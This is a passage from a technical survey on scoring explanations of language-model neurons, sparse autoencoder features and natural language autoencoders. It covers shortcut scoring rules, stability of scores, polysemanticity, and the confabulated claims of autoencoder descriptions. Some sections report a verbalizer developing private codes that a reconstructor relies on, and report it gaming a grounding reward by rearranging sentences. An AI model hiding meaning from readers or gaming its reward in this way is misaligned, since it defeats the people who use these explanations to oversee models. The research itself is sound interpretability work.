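Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test whether a label predicts where a feature is active. A label can instead describe the feature's effect on what the model writes next. EleutherAI found a feature in a Pythia model that was active on various function words and punctuation marks but made words such as "she" and "her" more likely to follow. The labels "active on certain function words" and "promotes female pronouns" can therefore both be correct. A detection scorer could easily give the second a low score, because the active excerpts may not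 contain any female pronouns.

Paulo and colleagues therefore added an intervention score. They change the feature's activation while the model writes, and measure how much the resulting text raises the probability that another model assigns to the label:

intervention score = average log p(label | text with the change) − average log p(label | text without it)

Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that look uninterpretable may just need a label that describes their effects.

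Bills and colleagues also proposed a test called ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed, compared with the change from using the neuron's average activation. Because this took a lot of compute, they mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. But *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels both on text and by intervening on the neurons, and found that a label with a high simulation score could still miss the neuron's causal role. Neuronpedia has also demonstrated scores based on natural language autoencoders, which are designed to rebuild an activation from text.

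### Scoring well without reading the label

A score is evidence for a label only if the scorer needed the label to achieve that score. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, checked whether this was the case using fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. Each set of results covered 20 active and 5 inactive excerpts.

The software cut the active excerpts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak was at the ninth token in 91.3 per cent of them. It marked the peak and any other token with at least 30 per cent of the peak's activation. In inactive excerpts, it marked random positions, which almost never included the ninth.

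Chen tried a rule that gives "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Over 1,001 sets of results, its balanced accuracy was 0.979, while the language models that had read the labels averaged 0.838. A second rule used only the number of marks, which averaged 3.6 in inactive excerpts and 1.9 in active ones, and reached 0.969. Both rules would score the same if every label on the site were wrong. They resemble the network that Camburu and colleagues described, which often chose the right label for a pair of sentences from only one of them.

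Neuronpedia had not saved the marks on the tokens, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's current code and had to infer which version had produced the originals. If the marks in the inactive excerpts are placed at random instead, the ninth-token rule averages 0.880 and beats the models in only 523 of the 1,001 sets. The counting rule does not depend on where the marks are, so its result of 0.969 is more reliable.

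Similar clues appeared elsewhere in different forms. In newer results for a Gemma model, the excerpts were longer and not centred on the peak, and the ninth-token rule's equivalent fell to 0.552. But the counting rule scored 0.981, against 0.794 for the models, in a small sample of 27 sets of results covering 12 features. OpenAI's simulation data lists each neuron's five most active excerpts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and none elsewhere had an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4.

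None of this proves that the models ignored the labels. GPT-4 never saw the order of OpenAI's excerpts, so it could not have used it. For three of the fuzzing scorers, Chen also checked the items where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, 16 for each scorer. The scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active excerpts whose ninth token was unmarked, and rejected all five inactive ones whose ninth token was marked. They showed no sign of following the position of the marks, although 16 items is very few. But their accuracy tended to be higher on features where the counting rule also did well, so they may have partly relied on the number of marks.

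### Better items and two controls

Chen shows how much a rule can learn from the marks alone:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + D)

D is the largest difference between the shares of active and inactive excerpts that have any given pattern of marks. If the ninth token is marked in 98 per cent of active excerpts and 2 per cent of inactive ones, D is at least 0.96, and a rule that checks this token scores 0.98. If marks follow the same distribution in both groups, D is zero and no rule that uses only the marks can score above 0.5. One way to match the distributions is to give each inactive excerpt the mark positions of a randomly chosen active one. Chen derived this remedy but did not test it.

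Chen also recommends reporting the score of the best label-free rule on the same items, so that readers can see how much the label adds. A second control is to shuffle the labels, so that the scorer receives a label written for a different feature. If the scorer was using the labels, its score should fall sharply.

To test the controls on cleaner data, Chen took 64-token excerpts of ordinary web text and varied the position of the peak at random. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial product whose design and training data are undisclosed. Jev's average correlation over 49 features was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The best rule that predicted activity at a single position scored 0.015. An open 8-billion-parameter Llama model also passed the shuffling test, scoring 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so the result does not depend entirely on Jev.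 Two other open models failed that test on OpenAI's neurons.

The shuffling test shows that the scorer read the labels and that they contained relevant information. It does not test whether a label is complete or the only correct one. The broad and narrow labels for "stop" would both score much higher than a label about cooking.

Training a scorer on flawed items can make the problem worse. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's stored excerpts, and it scored 0.526 on new features. An identical model trained without labels scored 0.438, 83 per cent as much. On the natural text, the model trained with labels fell to 0.193.

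### Does the same label win on different data?

Many features on Neuronpedia have more than one label, and a visitor may want to know which is best. Chen had Jev score all 105 stored labels for the 49 features on both the stored excerpts and the natural text. Forty-three features had two labels, five had three and one had four.

The same label came first on both sets of text for 36 of the 49 features, or 73 per cent. Picking at random would give 48 per cent. The winner changed for the other 13 features, but the change of text may not be the reason. When Chen split each set of excerpts in half, the two halves disagreed about the best label 25 per cent of the time for one set and 31 per cent for the other. Halves from different sets disagreed 29 per cent of the time. With only about ten natural excerpts per feature, the scores were too noisy to show whether the kind of text affected which label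 won.

Chen did not check whether the competing labels contradicted each other. Labels that describe different parts of a feature's activity, like the two for the buffer feature, may both be correct. A site that picks a winner could then discard a correct label because of which excerpts it happened to sample.

The ranking of features was more stable than the choice between labels. Jev's scores for the 49 features on the stored excerpts and on the natural text had a rank correlation of 0.73, although 44 features scored lower on the natural text. The flaws may have raised the scores on the stored excerpts, but those excerpts were also shorter and a larger share of them were active, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Chen's test did not show that the flaws change the order of the features.

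### How much the set-up matters

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found much less stability. They scored features from sparse autoencoders trained on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. To measure stability they used the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

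If three features always score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, whichever excerpts the researchers use, the ICC is 1. If each feature's score varies as much from run to run as scores differ between features, it is 0.5, and values near zero mean that the scores say almost nothing stable about individual features. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. The first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

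| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random sample of active excerpts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The last row matters most when several accounts are correct. A paraphrase is the same account in other words, so it should get nearly the same score. Simulation and detection mostly meet this standard, but fuzzing does not. This is a serious weakness in fuzzing, which agreed best with people's ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study, although that study used different models and a different scorer.

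Low figures in the first row are less worrying, since a feature that responds to computer code may rightly score differently on code and on Wikipedia. But the scores also changed between two collections of general web text, where this reason is less convincing.

Averages hid most of the instability. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. Yet for both simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one random sample of excerpts overlapped with the top ten in another little more than they would by chance. The choice of sample accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores, while the type of sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7 per cent. If a researcher compares two types using one sample, any difference in scores may therefore come from the choice of sample.

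Chen's scores were much steadier. Judging by how well the two halves of each set agreed, the two rankings of features would have had a correlation of about 0.9 if they had differed only through sampling error. The studies used different models, scorers and excerpts, so the amount of noise probably depends on the set-up, and researchers need to measure it each time.

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring with several random samples as a simple check. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the overlap between the top features is less than twice what chance would produce. Repeating the scoring would also help someone choosing between two labels for one feature. If the higher-scoring label changes from sample to sample, the scores are no reason to discard either one.

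## A GPT-2 neuron with five descriptions

When no single label covers everything that activates a neuron, one solution is to write several. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) did this for GPT-2 XL, whose neurons OpenAI had labelled in 2023. The paper's main example is feature 3815, a neuron in layer 47. OpenAI had listed it as "possibly monosemantic", meaning it might respond to only one thing. PRISM gave it five labels, including quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

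These labels are compatible, because a neuron can respond to a number in one text and to the word "a" in another. But a list of five is more likely than a single label to contain a lucky guess, so scoring has to distinguish luck from accuracy.

### How PRISM writes and tests labels

Kopf and colleagues first ran web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens. For each neuron, they averaged the activation over each excerpt and took 1,000 excerpts spread evenly across the top 1 per cent, because the few strongest might all have been about the same thing.

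A second model then turned each excerpt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for excerpts with similar meanings, and a standard clustering method sorted the excerpts into five groups. Finally, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read the 20 excerpts in each group that activated the neuron most, with the most active tokens marked, and wrote a label for the group.

PRISM gives every neuron five labels, even if the neuron responds to only one thing. It therefore also measures how similar the labels are. For one neuron, almost all the labels mentioned units of time, which suggests a single meaning.

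The clustering sorts whole excerpts by topic, not by what activated the neuron, so it can make one pattern look like several. If a neuron responds only to "a" before a length of time, as in "a week", excerpts about holidays, football and mortgages could still end up in different groups and get different labels.

To test a label, Gemini wrote ten new texts to match it, and the researchers compared them with 1,000 unrelated texts. The score, known as AUC, is the share of pairs in which the matching text activates the neuron more than the unrelated one:

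AUC = pairs in which the matching text is higher ÷ (matching texts × unrelated texts)

Ten matching texts and 1,000 unrelated ones make 10,000 pairs. If the matching text has the higher activation in 8,500 of them, the label scores 0.85. A label with no connection to the neuron scores about 0.5.

Some correct labels will score poorly on this test. Most English texts contain indefinite articles, so texts written to include them hardly differ from the unrelated texts. The label about articles could score near 0.5 even if feature 3815 responds to articles.

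### The best of five

Kopf and colleagues tested 60 neurons from layers 0, 20 and 40, so feature 3815 was not among them. In one control, each neuron received labels that PRISM had written for other neurons. In the other, Gemini labelled groups of randomly chosen texts.

| Labels | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the neuron | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Borrowed from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |
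| Written for random texts | 0.68 | 0.54 |

OpenAI's single labels for the same neurons scored 0.64. Kopf and colleagues compare this with PRISM's 0.85 and conclude that PRISM's descriptions are more accurate. But five borrowed labels scored 0.65 under the best-of-five rule, about the same as one label written for the neuron itself. The researchers call both controls' results almost random, which is fair for the averages but not for the best-of-five scores.

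Taking the best of several guesses raises a score even when none of the guesses is any good. The highest of five dice rolls averages 5.4, while a single roll averages 3.5. With labels, the luck comes partly from having only ten matching texts. Even if a label has nothing to do with the neuron, its ten texts will activate the neuron slightly more or less than the unrelated texts do. The standard deviation of the score from this source alone is

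√[(10 + 1,000 + 1) ÷ (12 × 10 × 1,000)] ≈ 0.09

On average, the best of five such scores is about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.5 + 1.16 × 0.09 ≈ 0.61. Luck would therefore account for most of the borrowed labels' 0.65. Some of these labels may also have happened to fit because, for instance, more than one neuron could respond to numbers.

Best-match scoring of human explanations compares one account with several references. Here, a method can produce several candidate accounts of the same neuron, so it can raise its score just by producing more of them.

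PRISM's labels contain real information. They score 0.20 higher than the borrowed ones under the best-of-five rule and 0.13 higher on average, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap in either case. But the experiment does not support the claim that five labels score 0.21 higher than one.

A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of attempts, for example by having OpenAI's method also write five labels per neuron and keeping the best. The researchers could also choose the best label using one set of texts and score it on another, so that a lucky first score wouldn't count. Comparing averages avoids selecting a label, and on that basis PRISM's 0.65 is no better than 0.64. Even a tie could favour PRISM, because a reader would learn more about the neuron from five different labels that are each as accurate as the single one.

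PRISM did worse on other models. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, its best label averaged 0.71, but its five labels together averaged 0.52, compared with 0.55 for a competing method that writes one label. For sparse autoencoder features in a Gemma model, the best of PRISM's five labels scored 0.54, lower than the 0.58 for the competitor's single label.

### Precision and coverage

Taking the best label or the average scores labels one at a time, so neither method shows how well a set describes a neuron as a whole. That takes two numbers:

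precision = active excerpts that fit at least one label ÷ all excerpts that fit at least one label

coverage = active excerpts that fit at least one label ÷ all active excerpts

Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 1,000 excerpts. Fifty of the active excerpts mention prices, 30 contain apologies and 20 name birds, with no overlap. None of the inactive excerpts mention prices, but 10 contain apologies and another 10 name birds.

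| Account | Excerpts that fit | Active excerpts that fit | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prices" | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "Informal writing" | 600 | 90 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| "Prices", "apologies" and "birds" | 120 | 100 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The first label is accurate but incomplete. The second covers nearly all the neuron's activity, but only because it fits more than half of all the excerpts. The set of three is the best account, but a scorer who looked only at the precision of individual labels would miss this. Taking the best label's precision gives the set 1.00, the same as "prices" alone. Averaging gives (1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67) ÷ 3 = 0.81, so adding two useful labels lowers the score.

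Both numbers need to be calculated on fresh excerpts, because anyone could get a perfect score on a fixed collection by writing a separate label for every active excerpt. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found a rule for 79 per cent of randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features, but only 26 per cent passed a test on held-out data. The rules usually described only the core of a feature's activity.

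The fresh excerpts must also include enough examples of anything a label might omit. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active only on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, about one token in 10,000. A random sample of text may mention neither, in which case the label "Socrates" gets a perfect score because it correctly predicts no activity. A high score on a real neuron can also be misleading. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Gemma model whose single label scored 0.93, although the neuron responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

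### Scoring each label on its own cluster

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different scoring rule, which does not penalise a label for being partial. GPT-4o reads the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a broad description. It then splits the description into separate conditions, and a clustering program groups those that mean nearly the same thing. GPT-4o rewrites one label per group for up to five rounds, producing eight candidates each time and keeping the one with the highest score. The score is the correlation used in simulation, but computed only on the label's own cluster of texts.

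In the example with prices, apologies and birds, this rule would test "apologies" only on the excerpts with apologies. That is reasonable if each label is meant to describe one part of the neuron's activity. But if the method produced no label for birds, "prices" and "apologies" would keep their scores while coverage fell to 0.80.

The rule can also fail to penalize labels that are too broad. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B received three labels: the word "Rolla", a town in Missouri; towns known for a particular institution or event; and all towns and cities in the world. An earlier method had described the same neuron as responding to certain American towns, mostly with universities, such as Corvallis and Auburn. The broadest label includes Paris, while the earlier description excludes it. But if Paris does not activate the neuron, none of the neuron's clusters will contain texts about Paris,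 so including it will not lower the broadest label's score.

Liu and colleagues report a figure for "semantic coverage", which is just the average number of concepts found per neuron. It was between 4.5 and 5.5 in the Llama layers they tested and between 2.2 and 2.5 in the Gemma and Qwen layers. A high count doesn't necessarily mean a neuron has many meanings. If the Llama neuron responds to every town in the world, its other two labels are redundant.

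Rewriting the labels raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Some of this gain could be luck, as with PRISM, because each round keeps the highest-scoring of eight candidates. The researchers score the candidates on texts that GPT-4o did not see when it wrote the first description, but they use the same texts to pick the winner, so those texts are no longer a fresh test of it.

### How common is the problem?

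Researchers have long thought that many neurons are polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so unrelated concepts have to share neurons.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and started the OpenAI project that labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. A neuron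 with one job on each side therefore counts as two clean poles, even though a full description needs two labels.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining cases only look polysemantic. During training, a neuron can start detecting things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might list these as unrelated.

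*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives a similar explanation for the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata found that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. "Cat faces and car fronts" and "V shapes" may both be correct descriptions at different levels of detail. Whether the neuron has one meaning or two depends on which description the researcher chooses. The "V shapes" description also predicts that the neuron will respond to other V shapes, such as an open shirt collar, which researchers can test.

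Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The essay has also drawn criticism. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

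More detailed evidence came in November from a companion paper co-authored by Cammarata, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It grouped the activations of neurons in a newer Qwen model by their role in the model's computation. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, although some were genuinely polysemantic. A judge model that read a neuron's description could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the inactive passages were random text, which favours broad descriptions.

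Tigges and colleagues focus on strong activations because removing the weakest 92.2 per cent raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same limit on error. Larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. This makes large models harder to read, but it does not contradict the estimate that most neurons have one main job.

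### Causes, effects and sparse autoencoders

A neuron can also be activated by several different things but have only one effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" in texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. "Password tools" and "the Gospels" are both correct labels for what activates the neuron, and "adds the name John" is a correct label for its effect.

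Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly to get features with only one meaning each. Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 of them in October 2026 and found that the features the models used most were slightly harder to describe. They measured use by "dominance", which is a feature's average share of the total activation:

dominance = average of (the feature's activation ÷ the activation of all features)

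A judge model read a feature's label and ranked three excerpts by how strongly they would activate the feature. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The judge ordered them correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 per cent for the rest. The gap is small, and two of the seven types of autoencoder did not show it. A wrong order may also mean only that the label is poor. However, the most dominant features also did worse on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true concepts and did not need a judge.

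The dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang treated two features as redundant if they push the model's internal state in nearly the same direction. In the median autoencoder, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many redundant partners per feature as the average. For example, one feature in a Pythia model is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active together only 7 times, out of 316 activations for the first and 57 for the second. Yet artificially activating either one made the word "aim" more likely. The two features need different labels for what activates them but could share a label for this effect.

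| | Cammarata | Shone and Dunlap | Zhang and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One side of a neuron's activations | A neuron | A sparse autoencoder feature |
| What they examined | The unit's main job | What it adds to the output | Whether a label predicts weak, medium and strong activations |
| Finding | About 90 per cent have one main job | Two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer | Correct ranking for 61.8 per cent of tests on dominant features and 64.1 per cent on others |

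These findings are compatible because they concern different units and define a meaning differently. None of them shows how many labels feature 3815 needs, but researchers could find out by varying its supposed triggers separately. They could write some texts with quantities but no indefinite articles, others with indefinite articles but no quantities, and personal stories with neither. The neuron needs several labels if each kind of text activates it, but one would be enough if it activates only when an article comes before a quantity, as in "a dozen".

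## Natural language autoencoders: text that must reconstruct an activation

A neuron's activation is a single number, but researchers also use "activation" for the list of thousands of numbers that make up a language model's whole state at one layer and one token. A natural language autoencoder turns this list into a few short paragraphs of English. The score depends on whether a second model can recover the numbers from the text alone, whereas scores for feature labels on Neuronpedia depend on predicting where a feature is active.

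### From numbers to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. They make two altered copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces an activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce

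error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. The researchers first scale every activation to the same length. They report the result as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − error ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

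The score needs no reference explanation because it compares the reconstructed activation with the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an article for general readers, explains that nobody can check a description of an activation directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so before the scoring starts, the researchers train them on references, which are summaries that another Claude model wrote of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of those summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective itself doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

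An autoencoder's first training examples can strongly affect how plausible its explanations are. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner started one autoencoder on implausible descriptions and another on ordinary ones. After training, the two explained almost the same share of the variance, 0.68 and 0.70, but a judge model rated only 0.7 per cent of the first one's claims plausible, against 7.6 per cent of the second one's.

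### The same score for different texts

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is high when the text is about law, and the second is high when someone is asking a question. A shopkeeper asks a model whether a rival may use her trademark, and the activation is (0.8, 0.6). Four descriptions might give these results:

| Description | True? | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
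| "A question about trademark law" | Yes | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.01 |
| "Someone wants legal advice" | Yes | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.01 |
| "A question about copyright law" | No | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.01 |
| "A recipe for leek soup" | No | (0.1, 0.0) | 0.85 |

The first two descriptions are compatible, and neither scores lower for differing from the other. But the third scores just as well, because this reconstructor treats "trademark" and "copyright" alike.

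### Identification and discrimination

Denamganaï found a real case like this in a released autoencoder for the model Qwen2.5-7B. One description made nine claims about a conversation, including that it concerned trademark compliance. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" made one claim false and left the other eight unchanged.

Denamganaï separates identification (working out which activation an account belongs to) from discrimination (working out which of several accounts of the same activation is true). In both tests, the reconstructor turned each candidate account into an activation, and the answer was the candidate whose activation was closest in angle to the real one.

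The identification test compared the verbalizer's description of each of 40 conversations with eight descriptions of other conversations. The matching description won all 320 comparisons. The discrimination test compared the original description with fluent versions in which another model had changed one, two or four claims while keeping at least 96 per cent of the wording. The original won only 56 to 64 per cent of these comparisons, where guessing would win 50 per cent. When one claim was changed, it won 60 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 47 to 73 per cent).

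The geometry explains why. The reconstruction already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error, so the new error is roughly

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

A single false claim therefore adds about 0.06 degrees to the reconstruction error. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim adds 1.78 degrees on average, about thirty times as much. Both are small next to the 24 degrees that a description of another conversation adds, but penalizing a paraphrase more than a false claim is wrong for anyone who wants to give equally correct accounts equal credit.

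One weakness of the discrimination result is that Denamganaï assumes the verbalizer's own description is true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to check a released autoencoder for the same Qwen model. The judge classed about 93 per cent of the autoencoder's claims as unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Some of Denamganaï's rival descriptions may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, and even a perfect scorer need not rate the original higher in those cases. The discrimination test also covers only one autoencoder and only claims that someone could check by reading the conversation.

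Winning the identification test does not make an account true, and losing it does not make one false. "Someone wants legal advice" is true of a great many activations, including some that belong to other conversations. Denamganaï therefore treats truth as a many-to-many relation, in which one activation has many true accounts and one account is true of many activations. A score that gave full marks to every true account would reward "the model is processing text". To avoid this, Denamganaï also measures how informative an account is:

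informativeness = −log₂(share of activations of which the account is true)

An account that is true of one activation in eight carries three bits, and one that is true of all of them carries none.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the score depends on each claim in a description. For 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, Dingeto replaced the claim with a false alternative and calculated

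grounding = score of the description − score with the claim flipped

On this scale, a mismatched activation would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The descriptions averaged 0.84, but only 2.1 per cent of the claims lowered the score by more than 0.05 when flipped. The true share is probably higher, because a related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

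Paraphrasing a description barely affected its score, while masking its content words made the score collapse. The score therefore depends mostly on the description's general subject. This fits Anthropic's practice of reading the descriptions for themes rather than single claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy for judging individual claims.

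Many of the details may not be in the activation. Dingeto trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read information directly from the activations. The probes were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. If a detail is missing, the verbalizer can only omit it or make it up, and the score hardly penalises making it up.

A claim can also be grounded and false. In an artificial setting where Dingeto knew every fact, all five ordinary training runs produced private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A verbalizer might always write "mirror" for a story about a lantern, and the reconstructor would still recover the right activation. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer, the share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23.

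Full-sized systems show less sign of such codes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse. Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions and also found little damage in most cases, although about one rewrite in twenty made the reconstruction considerably worse.

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, but it learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which raised the reward without grounding more claims. Dingeto had more success training the model under study to keep chosen facts easy for a probe to read. In a small Pythia model, 44 per cent of the words that the verbalizer attributed to the text actually appeared there, compared with 6 per cent without this training. But this only covers facts chosen in advance, and it changes the model that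 researchers wanted to explain.

### More useful and less accurate

Lek and colleagues separately scored the usefulness and accuracy of descriptions from four released autoencoders. To measure usefulness, one judge answered questions from the description alone, such as what the source text was about or which of ten continuations was the real one. Across the four autoencoders, it classified the source text correctly 79 to 86 per cent of the time and picked the right continuation at least 96 per cent of the time. To measure accuracy, another judge checked each claim against the source text and found 76 to 93 per cent of the claims unsupported or contradicted.

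A description can be both useful and wrong. In one example, the source text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader would correctly learn that the text is revealing someone's real name, but would get the name wrong.

When the researchers trained new autoencoders for three open models, usefulness and unsupported claims increased together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders, so the increase may depend on the model or how researchers measure it. A claim counts as unsupported if the source text does not back it, so a correct statement about the model's own processing could count as unsupported.

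Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, Flow-NLA. They point out that the usual score can give no credit for true and useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the description narrows it down to "east or west". The reconstructor must choose one direction. If it chooses east, the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the description, the average error is also 2 whichever direction it chooses, so the description doesn't improve the score.

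In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description "east or west" rules out north, which leaves east, so the description earns credit. The reward sums the results over many noise levels.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, usual score | Same, Flow-NLA | Correct classifications, usual score | Same, Flow-NLA |
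|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims, though most claims were still unsupported. It had little effect on classification, although predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification got slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus. The compass example shows why the new reward is sensitive to more information, but not why it should favour true claims, and Lek and colleagues say that it does not guarantee that claims are true.

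### A reward for factual accuracy

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded accuracy directly. They trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B in the usual way for 500 steps, with some extra inputs, and then for 50 more steps with a judge. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the document up to the point of the activation and four sampled continuations. It gave each description a score s from 1 to 9, which added

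0.0213 × (s − 5) ÷ 4

to the reward. Specific, correct claims earned the most and false ones cost heavily. Claims that the judge could not check, including those about the model's inner state, earned nothing and cost nothing.

Claims about the text became much more accurate. Most other results did not get worse, but the verbalizer became less likely to detect a concept that the researchers had added to the model's state.

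Using the judge throughout training worked less well because the descriptions became vague. One document announced a Korean language event at Cornell. The ordinary verbalizer placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the judge throughout described an academic event involving Korean language or culture in a "likely university setting". The second description avoided the false details by being less specific, even though the judge was instructed to give vague statements almost no credit.

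The judge has no reference explanation, so two descriptions that make different correct claims can both score 9. But it checks claims about the text against the document, and the activation may not represent the document accurately. If a model has misread "Austria" as "Australia", a faithful description of its activation would mention Australia and lose marks.

The missed concepts may be an example of this problem. When researchers add a concept to the model's state while it reads an unrelated document, a description that mentions the concept correctly describes the activation but has no support in the document. A verbalizer that has learned to avoid unsupported claims could easily leave the concept out. Bazzani and Mossing do not establish the cause, and the training did not include the injected concepts.

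### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even a description with no factual errors about the text might explain nothing. Šekrst and Geld imagine one that says a state occurs at words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state, and the second is about what the state does. If the first claim is enough for the reconstructor, deleting the second changes nothing. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would matter only if the new wording happened to shift the reconstruction.

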